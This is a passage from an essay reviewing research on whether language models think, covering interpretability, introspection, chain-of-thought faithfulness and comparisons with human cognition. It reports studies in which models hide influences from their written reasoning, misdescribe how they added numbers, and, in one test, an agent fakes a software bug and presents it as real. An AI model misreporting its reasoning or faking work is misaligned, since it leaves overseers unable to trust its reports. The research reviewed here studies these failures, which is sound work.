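Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a simpler explanation for some two-step answers. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could identify the country as France and then look up France's capital. Or it could combine a general sense of Frenchness with the request for a capital, and get Paris without identifying the country. Nanda thinks the difference in depth between the two swaps in Claude makes this shortcut unlikely in that case, and is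 persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results. He takes no firm view on whether this memory resembles a global workspace.

His team also tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He says they replicated the core claims, but the detailed results were mixed. Swaps only weakly affected what the model reported, and instructing it to hold a concept worked moderately well. The experiments with other languages and misspelled words worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model is weaker or because the team made mistakes. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so Qwen may well have been using the Frenchness shortcut. The replication supports the lens as a tool, but it doesn't yet show that the most thought-like result holds outside Claude.

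Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether training a model to change what it would say changes what it does, as it should if the model reasons with the states it uses for talking. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write a short reflection on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for one. They then tested it without interruptions on cases where an agent had faked a software bug and had to summarise its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means openly presenting the fake as real. When they suppressed 176 directions related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. On another test of deception, the same method reversed only part of the improvement. Nanda likes the technique but points out that other theories of how models work could have predicted the same result.

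### Noticing an inserted thought

A model may be able to describe some of its internal states and still be wrong about itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested whether a model's reports about itself match its internal states. He recorded how those states differ between text in capitals and the same text in ordinary type. He then told Claude Opus 4.1 that he might insert a thought, added this difference to its states, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude replied that it noticed what seemed to be a thought about loudness or shouting.

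With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude detected and correctly named the inserted concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never reported detecting a thought. That result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is well below 20%. Claude also reported detecting something before it named the concept, so it can't have relied on finding an odd word in its own answer.

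The workspace paper includes an easier version of this experiment. Gurnee and colleagues began Claude's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, so Claude only had to say what the thought was. With nothing inserted, its most likely answer was "elephant", so this version can't show whether Claude would have noticed an insertion. It does show how the report depends on J-space. When the researchers inserted a concept while Claude was reading the question, Claude named the right one in up to 54% of trials. This fell to 9% when they switched off the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that best carry J-space information between positions. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads didn't reduce it.

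Lindsey also tested whether Claude uses its earlier states to judge what it meant to say. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into one of its answers and asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude usually apologised and called the word a mistake. But when he also inserted the concept of bread into its states from before the word, Claude often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Its judgement therefore depended on those earlier states.

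Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), propose a minimal standard. A self-report counts as introspection if it correctly describes an internal state or mechanism that helped to cause the report. They don't count a model's description of how it wrote a poem, because the model may well be repeating how people describe writing poems. They do count a case in which a model writes a sentence and correctly infers from the sentence's style whether its own temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is high or low. The temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the report.

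This standard is easy to meet. Anyone else who read the sentence could infer the same thing about the temperature, so the model has no special access to itself. Lindsey's successful trials meet a stricter standard, because the inserted concept was not in any text that Claude or anyone else could read. But Claude failed to detect the concept about four times out of five.

### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

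The clearest case of a false self-report involves a simple sum. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, who traced the route from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also studied how the same model adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the total at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total must end in 5. Neither path is enough by itself, but together they give Claude's answer of 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

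The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method schools teach, not the one the researchers found inside the model. Claude was right that the last digits mattered, but it left out the estimate and included a carrying step for which they saw no evidence.

Claude's training could explain this mismatch. Training rewarded Claude for getting sums right, which led it to develop its own method. It also rewarded Claude for predicting how people explain sums, and people describe carrying. Nothing in that training required the explanation to match the method.

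The same experiment found two calculations that together produced the answer, so the false report doesn't show, as some people conclude, that Claude wasn't really working anything out. The false report is a reason not to rely on a model's description of how it thinks, but it isn't evidence of whether the model thinks.

### People misreport their reasons too

People often give false explanations of their own choices, so a false explanation doesn't show that no thinking took place. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. 12% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far left, and 40% chose the pair on the far right. When asked why they had chosen that pair, none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position had influenced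 them when the researchers suggested it.

In another experiment, people memorised word pairs that included "ocean" and "moon". This made them about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their judgements with common-sense theories about what usually causes such judgements. Outside observers who know only the situation tend to give the same explanations, so people don't seem to use any special knowledge of what happened in their own minds.

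Dehaene and Naccache compare Claude's account of addition with human errors of this kind. They cite research on choice blindness, in which people choose one of two photographs, are given the other by sleight of hand, and then explain why they preferred the one they were given. Claude's made-up reason for "bread" is quite similar, because in both cases the explanation fits what the speaker seems to have chosen, whether or not it had anything to do with the choice.

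The parallel is weaker for the sum. Nisbett and Wilson studied influences that people didn't notice, but Dehaene and Naccache point out that people can introspect on slow, step-by-step calculations. Someone who adds 36 and 59 can usually tell you whether they carried the 1 or rounded 59 up to 60 and then subtracted 1. Claude described a slow method after using a fast one. A closer human comparison is adding 6 and 9, because most adults just know the answer is 15. If you asked them how they got it, they might describe counting on from 9, even though they didn't count.

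People often know the intermediate results of their thinking even when they can't explain how they reached them. Claude might too, since the lens showed 21 and 42 in J-space, in the format Claude uses for reports, while it calculated 49. But the researchers read these totals with the lens and didn't ask Claude for them. They could test this by asking Claude for the middle total, swapping 42 for another number, and checking whether its report and its final answer change together.

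## Evidence from written reasoning

Before answering a hard question, many current chatbots write pages of text that looks like someone working the problem out. This text might be the process that sceptics say is missing between the question and the answer. But models have trained on a great deal of written human reasoning, so they could be imitating its style while getting the answer some other way. One way to decide is to see what a model can do without the text, which depends partly on how many steps fit into one forward pass.

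### How writing adds steps

Put a ball under one of five cups in a row and start swapping cups. If the ball starts at position $p_0$ and $s_i$ is the effect of the $i$-th swap, then after $n$ swaps the ball is at

$$p_n = s_n(s_{n-1}(\dots s_1(p_0)\dots)).$$

Suppose a ball starts at position 2, and you swap the contents of positions 2 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 4 and 5, then 1 and 5. The ball goes to 4, stays there, goes to 5 and ends at 1. Each swap is easy to follow, but you can't tell whether the last one moves the ball unless you know where the earlier ones left it.

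A forward pass goes through the same number of layers whether the prompt lists four swaps or four thousand. A longer list only adds tokens to process in parallel. A model that writes the position after each swap, as in "4, 4, 5, 1", avoids this limit because it gets a new forward pass for every swap. In each pass, it only has to read the last position it wrote and apply the next swap.

The network could use fewer layers than there are swaps by merging neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then merging those in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds would cover 1,024 swaps, but the number of rounds still grows as the list gets longer. Some problems have a shortcut that avoids this growth. With only two cups, for example, the ball ends up where it started if the number of swaps is even, and a network can count swaps in a single pass.

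In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much expressive power a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps before it answers. They state their results in terms of $n$, the length of the prompt.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, which probably excludes following many swaps |
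| About $\log n$ | Very little more; they know of no specific problem where this helps |
| In proportion to $n$ | Imitate any machine that reads the prompt once and has a fixed number of states, such as one that tracks the ball |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | Solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of $n$ |

Some of these limits are only probable because they depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists accept but nobody has proved. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer that writes $T$ tokens can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can. They also showed, without relying on a conjecture, that a network that rounds every number to a fixed precision can't work out the combined effect of arbitrarily many rearrangements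 of five objects without writing. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on the text it writes can imitate any computer program.

These theorems show whether suitable weights exist, but not whether training will find them. They also describe what happens as prompts grow without limit, so we can't use them to calculate how many swaps a particular chatbot can follow in one pass.

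In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested small transformers with and without written reasoning. Each network read a series of rearrangements of five objects and had to name their combined effect from 60 possibilities, so a random guess would be right 1.7% of the time. Networks that wrote down the running result after each step scored 100% on series of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Networks trained to answer without writing could follow about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

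One of their findings fits the theory less neatly. Networks that wrote only some of the running results, such as every second one, did no better than guessing. But a four-layer network can follow 30 rearrangements in one pass, so it can clearly merge two. The failure probably comes from how the networks learned rather than from a lack of layers.

### Thoughts as actions on oneself

Developers who train models with reinforcement learning usually reward the final answer and ignore the steps, so it is not obvious why a model would learn to write steps at all. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) answer this by formally defining a thought as an action that changes only the agent's own state, without changing the world or earning a reward. For a language model, that state is the text it has written so far that won't count as part of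 its answer.

In their model, each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a number $\gamma$ slightly below one, so thinking has a cost. Suppose an agent is in situation $s$ with its own state $\tau$, and a thought would change $\tau$ to $\tau'$. Learning from reward favours the thought if

$$\gamma\, v(s,\tau') > q(s,\tau,a) \quad \text{for every ordinary action } a,$$

where $v$ is the reward the agent can expect after the thought, and $q$ is the reward it can expect if it acts at once. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 for a correct sum. If a model is right 10% of the time when it answers immediately and 90% of the time after writing a subtotal, the subtotal is worth writing, because $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ is more than 0.10. If the model is already right 85% of the time, the subtotal isn't worth the delay.

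Reward alone can therefore produce thinking only in an agent that already acts better in some thought states than in others. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten squares that has a reward at the right-hand end. The agent has two possible thought states, and at first it walks left in one and right in the other. After one round of learning, an agent in the left-walking state switches to the right-walking state and then walks to the reward. After ten rounds, it walks right from either state without switching. They prove that the best possible agent never thinks, because it can already choose the best action without doing so.

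That proof assumes that the agent's behaviour can be any function of its situation, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits the functions it can compute in one pass. If a list of swaps is long enough, no amount of training will let the network find the ball in one pass, so writing out its reasoning should remain worthwhile.

To check whether language models meet the condition, Hanna and Corrado had eleven open models add five four-digit numbers, either directly or with the correct running subtotals in the prompt. The subtotals raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 5% to 96% and Llama-2-7b's from 0% to 49%. Because the researchers supplied the subtotals, the models had only one addition left to do. The experiment shows that the models benefit from correct intermediate results, but it doesn't show that they would write correct ones themselves.

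In another experiment, they trained a small transformer to move around a five-by-five grid, pairing the letter A with walks to the bottom right corner and the letter B with walks to the top left. They then rewarded it for visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left. A version that could output the letters learned this much faster than one that couldn't, although the letters had no effect on the grid. After training, the version with letters output A, walked to the bottom right, output B and walked to the top left.

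This account helps explain why a system would come to talk to itself, but its definition of thinking is very broad. The letter A works as a cue that past training has linked to a walk. Hanna and Corrado would count the letter as a thought, but on most of the stricter philosophical accounts it wouldn't be an inference.

### Erasing, cutting and shuffling the text

To test whether real models depend on what they write, researchers let a model finish its text, change the text, and then make the model answer immediately. A study by He and colleagues used this method on four open models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, in competition mathematics. Replacing the text with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. On the 2024 AIME, a harder American competition, Qwen3-32B lost 82 points. The largest model solved more MATH-500 problems without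 its text than the smaller ones did, but its accuracy fell by about as much as theirs.

These large effects show that the text contributes to the answers, but they don't prove that the problems are impossible to solve in one pass. The researchers also put the rearrangement problem into words for Qwen3-32B. With only four rearrangements, it got 62% right with its text and at most 3% without it. Since a two-layer network can learn to follow eight rearrangements in one pass, Qwen3-32B surely has enough layers to follow four, so it needs the text because of what it has learned to do.

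Results from cutting the written reasoning short are harder to interpret. With only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of its reasoning, Qwen3-32B got 13%, 33% and 60% of the AIME problems right. These figures are close to the share of cases in which the remaining text already stated the answer (16%, 38% and 68%). A test like this therefore mostly measures how early the answer appears in the text.

When He et al. shuffled the sentences after the model had written them, accuracy changed by less than five points. By then the model only had to find the sentence that gave the answer, so this result doesn't show that the order of the steps is unimportant while the model is writing them. When they shuffled the individual tokens, accuracy fell as low as with no text, even though the answer was still intact in 33% to 45% of the scrambled texts. He et al. attribute this to the sequential work of putting the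 tokens back in order. A simpler explanation is that nothing in the scrambled text showed which number was the answer.

### Hints that the text leaves out

A model's written reasoning can help cause its answer without being faithful, that is, without correctly describing what produced the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested for this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they gave models a series of multiple-choice examples in which the right option was always (A), followed by a new question. The pattern made the models more likely to choose (A), even when it was wrong. In their written reasoning, the models argued for (A) on other grounds and didn't mention the pattern.

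Yanda Chen and colleagues used a similar method on newer models trained to write long reasoning (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). They put a hint about the answer in the prompt. When the hint changed a model's answer, the model often didn't mention the hint in its reasoning.

These results are a good reason not to treat the text as a complete record of why a model answered as it did, but they don't show that the text has no effect. If a hint leads a model to write an argument for (A), the argument may then make (A) more likely. A model can also answer most multiple-choice questions without any written steps, so it can leave out what influenced it and still reach its answer. That is much harder when the answer depends on a long series of results that the model can't compute in one pass. For example, a model that never records the ball's position in any form will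 lose track of it.

### Filler and false steps

Even meaningless text can help a model solve problems. In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small Llama-type models to write rows of dots before answering. Buckner reports in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* that these models scored between 94% and 100% on two artificial tasks that they couldn't solve without the dots. The dots helped more as the problems got longer and more complex.

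The dots contain no information, so the useful work must happen in the internal states computed at each dot. He and his colleagues point out that the dots let a network do more calculations at the same time, but no more steps in a row. This can help with a question such as whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, because the network can check many triples at once, but not with the cups, where each result depends on the last. The models in the mathematics experiments also weren't trained to use filler, which could be another reason it didn't help them.

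A more surprising result comes from Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. Before each path, the training data included the log of A\*, a standard search program. A\* keeps a list of squares it could explore next, and always picks the one with the lowest value of

$$f = g + h,$$

where $g$ is the distance from the start and $h$ is an estimate of the distance left. A checking program could replay any log that a network wrote and find mistakes in it.

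Networks trained on paths alone solved 10% of new mazes. Networks trained with the correct logs as well solved 80%, and the logs they produced were valid in 98% of those cases. The researchers then paired each maze in the training data with the log of a different maze. Networks trained on this data solved 83%, but none of their logs were valid. On mazes with a different kind of layout, another network trained with swapped logs solved 95%, compared with 62% for one trained with correct logs.

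Rewarding only correct paths didn't correct the steps either. In one network trained on correct logs, it raised accuracy from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct paths with a valid log fell from 81% to 43%. The checker rejects even a long log for a single mistake, so some of the invalid logs may have been mostly right. But this strictness doesn't explain why the swapped logs were invalid, since they were unrelated to the maze from the start.

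A log that has nothing to do with the maze can't carry results about the maze from one pass to the next, so the network must be working out the path some other way. Each move it writes can build on the moves before it, but that is also true of networks trained on paths alone, which usually fail. The extra tokens might let the network do more computation, as the dots did, or they might make the task easier to learn. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that a consistent pattern in the training data is what helps, because training on a mix of correct and swapped logs worked worse than training on only one type.

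The maze and cup results are compatible. A network can evidently learn to solve many mazes without using a record of the search, but it can't follow a long enough series of cup swaps without a record of the result so far. Neither task shows how much of a chatbot's text on a mathematics problem is a working record and how much is closer to the swapped logs.

### The case against calling the text thought

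*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, argues that calling this text "thoughts" is harmful. In the group's user study, people who saw the text trusted the answer more, whether or not it was right. Developers may also give up accuracy to make the text readable. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned from rewards alone, mixed English and Chinese in its text. Kambhampati and colleagues say that accuracy fell when the company retrained the model to write clean English.

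Kambhampati and colleagues are particularly critical of DeepSeek's claim that its model had an "aha moment" when it wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something. They argue that a model has no such internal state to change, and that the next forward pass differs only in having one more token as input. But the text alone doesn't show why the model wrote "aha". The internal states that made the word likely might represent a newly found solution, or just the fact that "aha" often appears at such points.

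Their own suggestion is that the text works as an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, the model learns to write some text $A$ such that

$$P(\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T + A) > P(\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T).$$

The formula can hold even if $A$ makes no sense to people. But it also holds for the cups, where writing "4" helps because the ball is at position 4. The formula describes whether the text helps, not how. If the text helps by recording a result that the next step depends on, it does what written working does for a person.

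Kambhampati and colleagues question only whether people can rely on the text as an explanation, and say they have no objection to studying how it helps the model. The evidence supports their doubts about the text as an explanation. *State over Tokens* distinguishes between tokens as carriers of a computation and tokens as English sentences. A model could write "apple" whenever the ball was at position 1 and "pear" whenever it was at position 2. The model would need this text to reach its answer, but someone reading it as English would think it was about fruit rather than the ball's position.

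### Reasoning without words

If the words matter only because they carry results forward, something other than words could carry those results. An ordinary model turns the vector at the end of each pass into a single token before the next pass begins. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that token can hold at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. A vector of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 40,960 bits, although a network may not be able to use most of that capacity.

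In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues fed one of the model's internal vectors back into it in place of a token. Kambhampati and colleagues cite this as evidence that models can become more accurate when their intermediate steps don't have to be words. Other researchers have built models that run the same block of layers several times before choosing a token.

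These designs have the same limit as written text. He and colleagues show that if the number of wordless steps is fixed in advance, the model can't solve anything that a fixed number of layers couldn't, so the number of steps has to grow with the problem for the model to solve more.

*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) describes a related design, the Thought Gestalt model. It compresses each finished sentence into one vector, then uses those vectors instead of the earlier words when it predicts later sentences. With 85 million weights and 50 million tokens of training text, it predicted new text slightly better than a comparable GPT-2, scoring a perplexity of 23.2 against 24.0 (lower is better). This shows that a network can learn useful sentence-sized states from next-token prediction alone, though the model still writes in words and the comparison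 didn't test multi-step problem solving.

Reasoning steps that use no words make it hard to argue that a model thinks in written language. The cups problem requires the model to feed each result into the next step, and a vector could carry that result as well as a word could. If the model used vectors, anyone who wanted to know what it was doing would have to examine them, because there would be no text to read.

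### Text as inner speech

Buckner gives the text a more modest role. He begins with Plato, who described thinking as the soul's conversation with itself, and with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who noticed that young children talk themselves through difficult tasks. A child learning to tie shoelaces, for example, may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears to remember the next step. Vygotsky argued that this speech later becomes silent and continues to help adults plan and pay attention.

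Buckner doesn't think a language model alone is a good candidate for a mind. In his view it lacks stable goals, lasting memories of its own past and a single point of view. He proposes treating it as one part of a larger system, where it would do what inner speech does in people.

His best example is Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google. One program describes the scene in words, another reports whether the last action succeeded, and a language model reads these reports and writes the next step of the plan. When researchers gave the robot a block too heavy to lift and hinted at the reason for the failure, the language model proposed finding a lighter one. The text matters here because other parts of the system act on it and the results change what the model writes next.

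In another system, called Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 writes several possible next steps, and a separate procedure scores them and drops the unpromising ones. Buckner reports that in a game where the player has to make 24 from four given numbers, the system succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 7.3% for GPT-4 alone. Most of that improvement comes from being able to abandon a bad start, which depends on the search procedure as much as on the text GPT-4 writes.

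People differ greatly in how much inner speech they report, and some report almost none. Buckner cites a study in which people with little inner speech did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but about as well as others at switching between tasks. He concludes that inner speech is one of several ways to reason, along with mental images and counting on fingers. So even if a chatbot's text works like inner speech, a model that answers without writing out its reasoning could still be thinking. Buckner also leaves open whether the text would count as reasoning without other parts of the system to check it and decide what to do with it.

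## Comparison with human thinking

If a chatbot's written reasoning works like inner speech, it matters how much human thinking depends on language. Neuroscientists have fairly clear evidence that much of it doesn't, and some sceptics have used this to argue that language models can't think.

### Thinking without language

Reading, listening, speaking and writing all draw on one set of brain areas, mostly on the left side, known as the language network. Researchers locate it with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, by finding the areas that respond more when people read sentences than when they read strings of made-up words. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews studies showing that these areas stay largely inactive while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or work out what someone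 else believes. Those tasks rely on other brain networks, some of them close by.

Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but not which ones the task needs, so patients with brain damage provide stronger evidence. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to use words and grammar, can still solve mathematical problems, plan, reason about causes and understand what another person thinks. Other people with brain damage have full command of language but struggle to reason.

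Most of these patients learned to think before they lost language, so their cases can't rule out that language helped them learn. Fedorenko and colleagues therefore also discuss deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign, who may go years with almost no language. These children can still learn mathematics and reason through chains of cause and effect, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. So language doesn't seem necessary for any kind of thinking that researchers have tested, but it could still help a great deal.

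Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, replies that language creates thoughts, and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. He argues from linguistic theory and the philosophy of art. Patients who have lost grammar but can still do algebra are hard to reconcile with this view, unless some inner language survives the damage. They also make it hard to maintain that people think only in words, although they don't show that people think in an inner code of the kind Fodor described.

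### From brains to machines

In November 2025 Benjamin Riley, who runs the venture Cognitive Resonance, applied this research to AI in an essay for The Verge. Landymore quotes the essay's main claims in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*. Riley argues that human thinking is largely independent of language, and that language models "emulate the communicative function of language", not the separate process of reasoning. He concludes that there is little reason to expect ever better models of language to think.

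The argument depends on what "a model of language" means. Developers train these networks on language, but the networks may do more than the brain's language areas do. The training text includes proofs, chess games and repair manuals, and predicting them well takes more than grammar. Researchers trained Othello-GPT only on lists of moves, yet its predictions depended on an internal encoding of the board. Similarly, a network trained on worked sums might learn to add, which people do with parts of the brain outside the language areas.

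*The Larger Language Mistake*, a blog post by rollofthedice2, makes a similar reply. Fedorenko and colleagues write that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought, and the post argues that a reflection has to preserve some of the structure of the original. Separate brain areas therefore don't imply that language and thought carry separate information. This is a good answer to Riley, but it shows only that a model could learn something about thinking from text. Experiments on a particular model's internal states are needed to find out whether it has.

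Riley adds that a person without language can still think and fall in love, while a language model without language is nothing. That is true, but it describes where the model's information comes from rather than whether it thinks. A person who had never received any sensory information would also have very little to think about, but it doesn't follow that thinking is just sensation.

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild draws almost the opposite lesson from the success of language models. In *Language and Thought* (2024), he argues that the only AI systems able to reason across many subjects are those trained extensively on language. He explains this by the fact that language leaves out most of the detail. Thirty seconds of low-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, and all of *War and Peace* about 3. Predicting what happens next is far easier from a short description than from millions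 of pixels, so language may be a good medium for reasoning as well as for communication.

However, these systems might succeed because of the enormous number of facts and arguments that people have written down, and not because of the format of text. Rothschild also leaves open how far language shapes human thinking. His argument is compatible with the evidence from patients with aphasia, because language can be an excellent medium for reasoning without being the only one.

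### Knowing a language and using it

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) applies the neuroscience more carefully. It distinguishes formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using the language to get things done. Someone with formal competence knows to use "are" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", and knows that "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine although "a days" is not. Functional competence also requires reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

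Mahowald and colleagues use the distinction between formal and functional competence to counter two common mistakes. Some people hear fluent language and assume there is thought behind it, as ELIZA's users did. Others see a model fail at reasoning and conclude that it is a bad model of language. Mahowald and colleagues judged that the models of the time had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. They thought that predicting words might not be enough to fix this, and that a model might need separate mechanisms for language and thought, either built in or developed during training.

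The distinction has held up better than the verdict. As they had noted, developers were already supplementing word prediction with other training and outside tools, and performance on reasoning tasks has since improved greatly, though it is still uneven. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got every question right on the AIME, but less than 75% on a contest for eight- to ten-year-olds. Contests for young children often use pictures, which could explain part of the gap, but a child who couldn't do the easier contest wouldn't be able to do the AIME.

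A language model's thinking is also difficult to test apart from its language. A patient with aphasia can compose music or solve a puzzle with their hands to show that they still think. Van Dijk (2025) points out in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* that a text model has to read the question and write the answer. If it fails, the wording may have misled it, and if it succeeds, it may have relied on links between words that no human solver would use.

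Researchers can get around this by disabling parts of a model, much as a stroke damages parts of a brain. In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models' responses to sentences and to strings of made-up words, as neuroscientists do with people, and found units in 18 models that respond more to sentences. Switching off these units badly damaged the models' performance on language tests, while switching off the same number of random units did not. Some models also had units specialised for reasoning or for social situations, but this varied greatly between models. In the J-space experiments, heavy suppression left Claude able to judge grammar but almost unable to answer two-step questions. So models also have some separation between language and reasoning, though not the consistent division that scans show in people.

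### Predicting brain activity

Researchers can also compare models with people by testing whether a model's internal states predict human brain activity. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did this with 43 models in *The neural architecture of language* (2021). They took brain recordings of people reading or hearing sentences, ran the same sentences through each model, and fitted a linear regression from the model's internal states to the brain responses. They then used the regression to predict the responses to sentences left out of the fitting.

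Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model could not predict them exactly. The researchers estimated the best achievable result by predicting one person's responses from other people's, and divided by it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r_{\text{model}}}{r_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

On one set of scans, the best models, including a version of GPT-2, scored close to 100% of the ceiling, the most that any model could be expected to explain. But that ceiling was a correlation of only about 0.32, so even a model that reaches it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the recorded signal ($0.32^2 \approx 0.10$).

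*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), by Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues, identifies a more serious problem. Brain activity drifts slowly, so sentences that people read close together produce similar recordings. If a study fits its regression on some sentences of a passage and tests it on their neighbours, anything that identifies the passage will predict well. When Feghhi and colleagues randomly divided the sentences in the recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used, a simple measure of closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. When they kept neighbouring sentences together, the length and position of a sentence explained everything that an untrained GPT-2 had seemed to predict. Trained models predicted more, but much of their advantage came from simple features such as the meanings of individual words.

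Even a clean result would show only that both systems hold some of the same information about a sentence, because a regression can map between very different arrangements of that information. As with a probe, the result wouldn't show how either system uses it.

Another limit of these studies is that they mostly test how well models predict activity in the brain's language network, which is largely inactive when people reason. A model could match that network perfectly and still reason in a completely different way from people, or not at all. Tenenbaum, whose colleagues did some of this work, notes that even the small GPT-2 can predict the network's responses, and takes this as evidence that such models capture formal competence.

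### Prediction in the brain

Many neuroscientists think the brain is a prediction machine. According to the theory of predictive processing, it constantly predicts sensory input and uses the errors to correct its model of the world. Newport notes that Jeff Hawkins's 2004 book *On Intelligence* argues for something like the view that thinking is prediction from a compressed model. If human thought is prediction too, the fact that a language model predicts can't count as evidence that it doesn't think.

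People predict words. A word's surprisal, the usual measure of how unexpected it is, is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the word's probability given the preceding text. A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/4,096 has 12 bits. People tend to read words with high surprisal more slowly. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the brains of nine patients listening to a podcast, and found that activity just before a word began carried information about that word.

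The second finding has another possible explanation. Neighbouring words are related, so brain activity that reflects the words already heard also carries information about the next one, whether or not the brain is predicting it. Schönmann and colleagues showed in 2025 that systems that make no predictions can produce the same pattern.

The comparison also fails because the predictions work differently. In predictive processing, higher brain areas send predictions down to lower ones, and the errors travel back up and immediately update the brain's interpretation of its input. In a forward pass, later layers send nothing back to earlier ones. When a model is answering a user, nothing computes an error, because the next input is usually a token drawn from the model's own probabilities.

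A model can become less like a human reader as it gets better at predicting text. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (2023), Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that as models grew and predicted text more accurately, their surprisals matched people's reading times less well. The large models were too good at predicting rare words, such as names, which slow people down. This fits the argument that predicting human text is a different task from writing it.

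On WBUR's *Brainwaves* in February 2026, Melanie Mitchell accepted that people predict words, often well, but said that much more goes on in the brain. One can say the same of a language model's layers. Saying that either system predicts words describes what it achieves but explains little about how it does so.

### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, an ambitious attempt to make a language model behave like people. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict each participant's next choice.

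They tested Centaur on participants whose data it had not seen. They scored each model by the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for each experiment 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments in which the researchers compared them.

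Centaur also predicted people's choices well in some tasks that differed from its training data. In one game in that data, players choose between spaceships that fly to different planets in search of treasure. Centaur still predicted their choices well when the spaceships were changed to magic carpets. Binz and colleagues see Centaur as a step towards a general theory of the human mind.

Critics questioned whether Centaur predicts people's choices by understanding what they were asked to do. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order to always answer J. A person given that order would answer J. Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices, and on some tasks it still beat the psychologists' models. It generally did best with the original instructions, so it didn't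 ignore them entirely.

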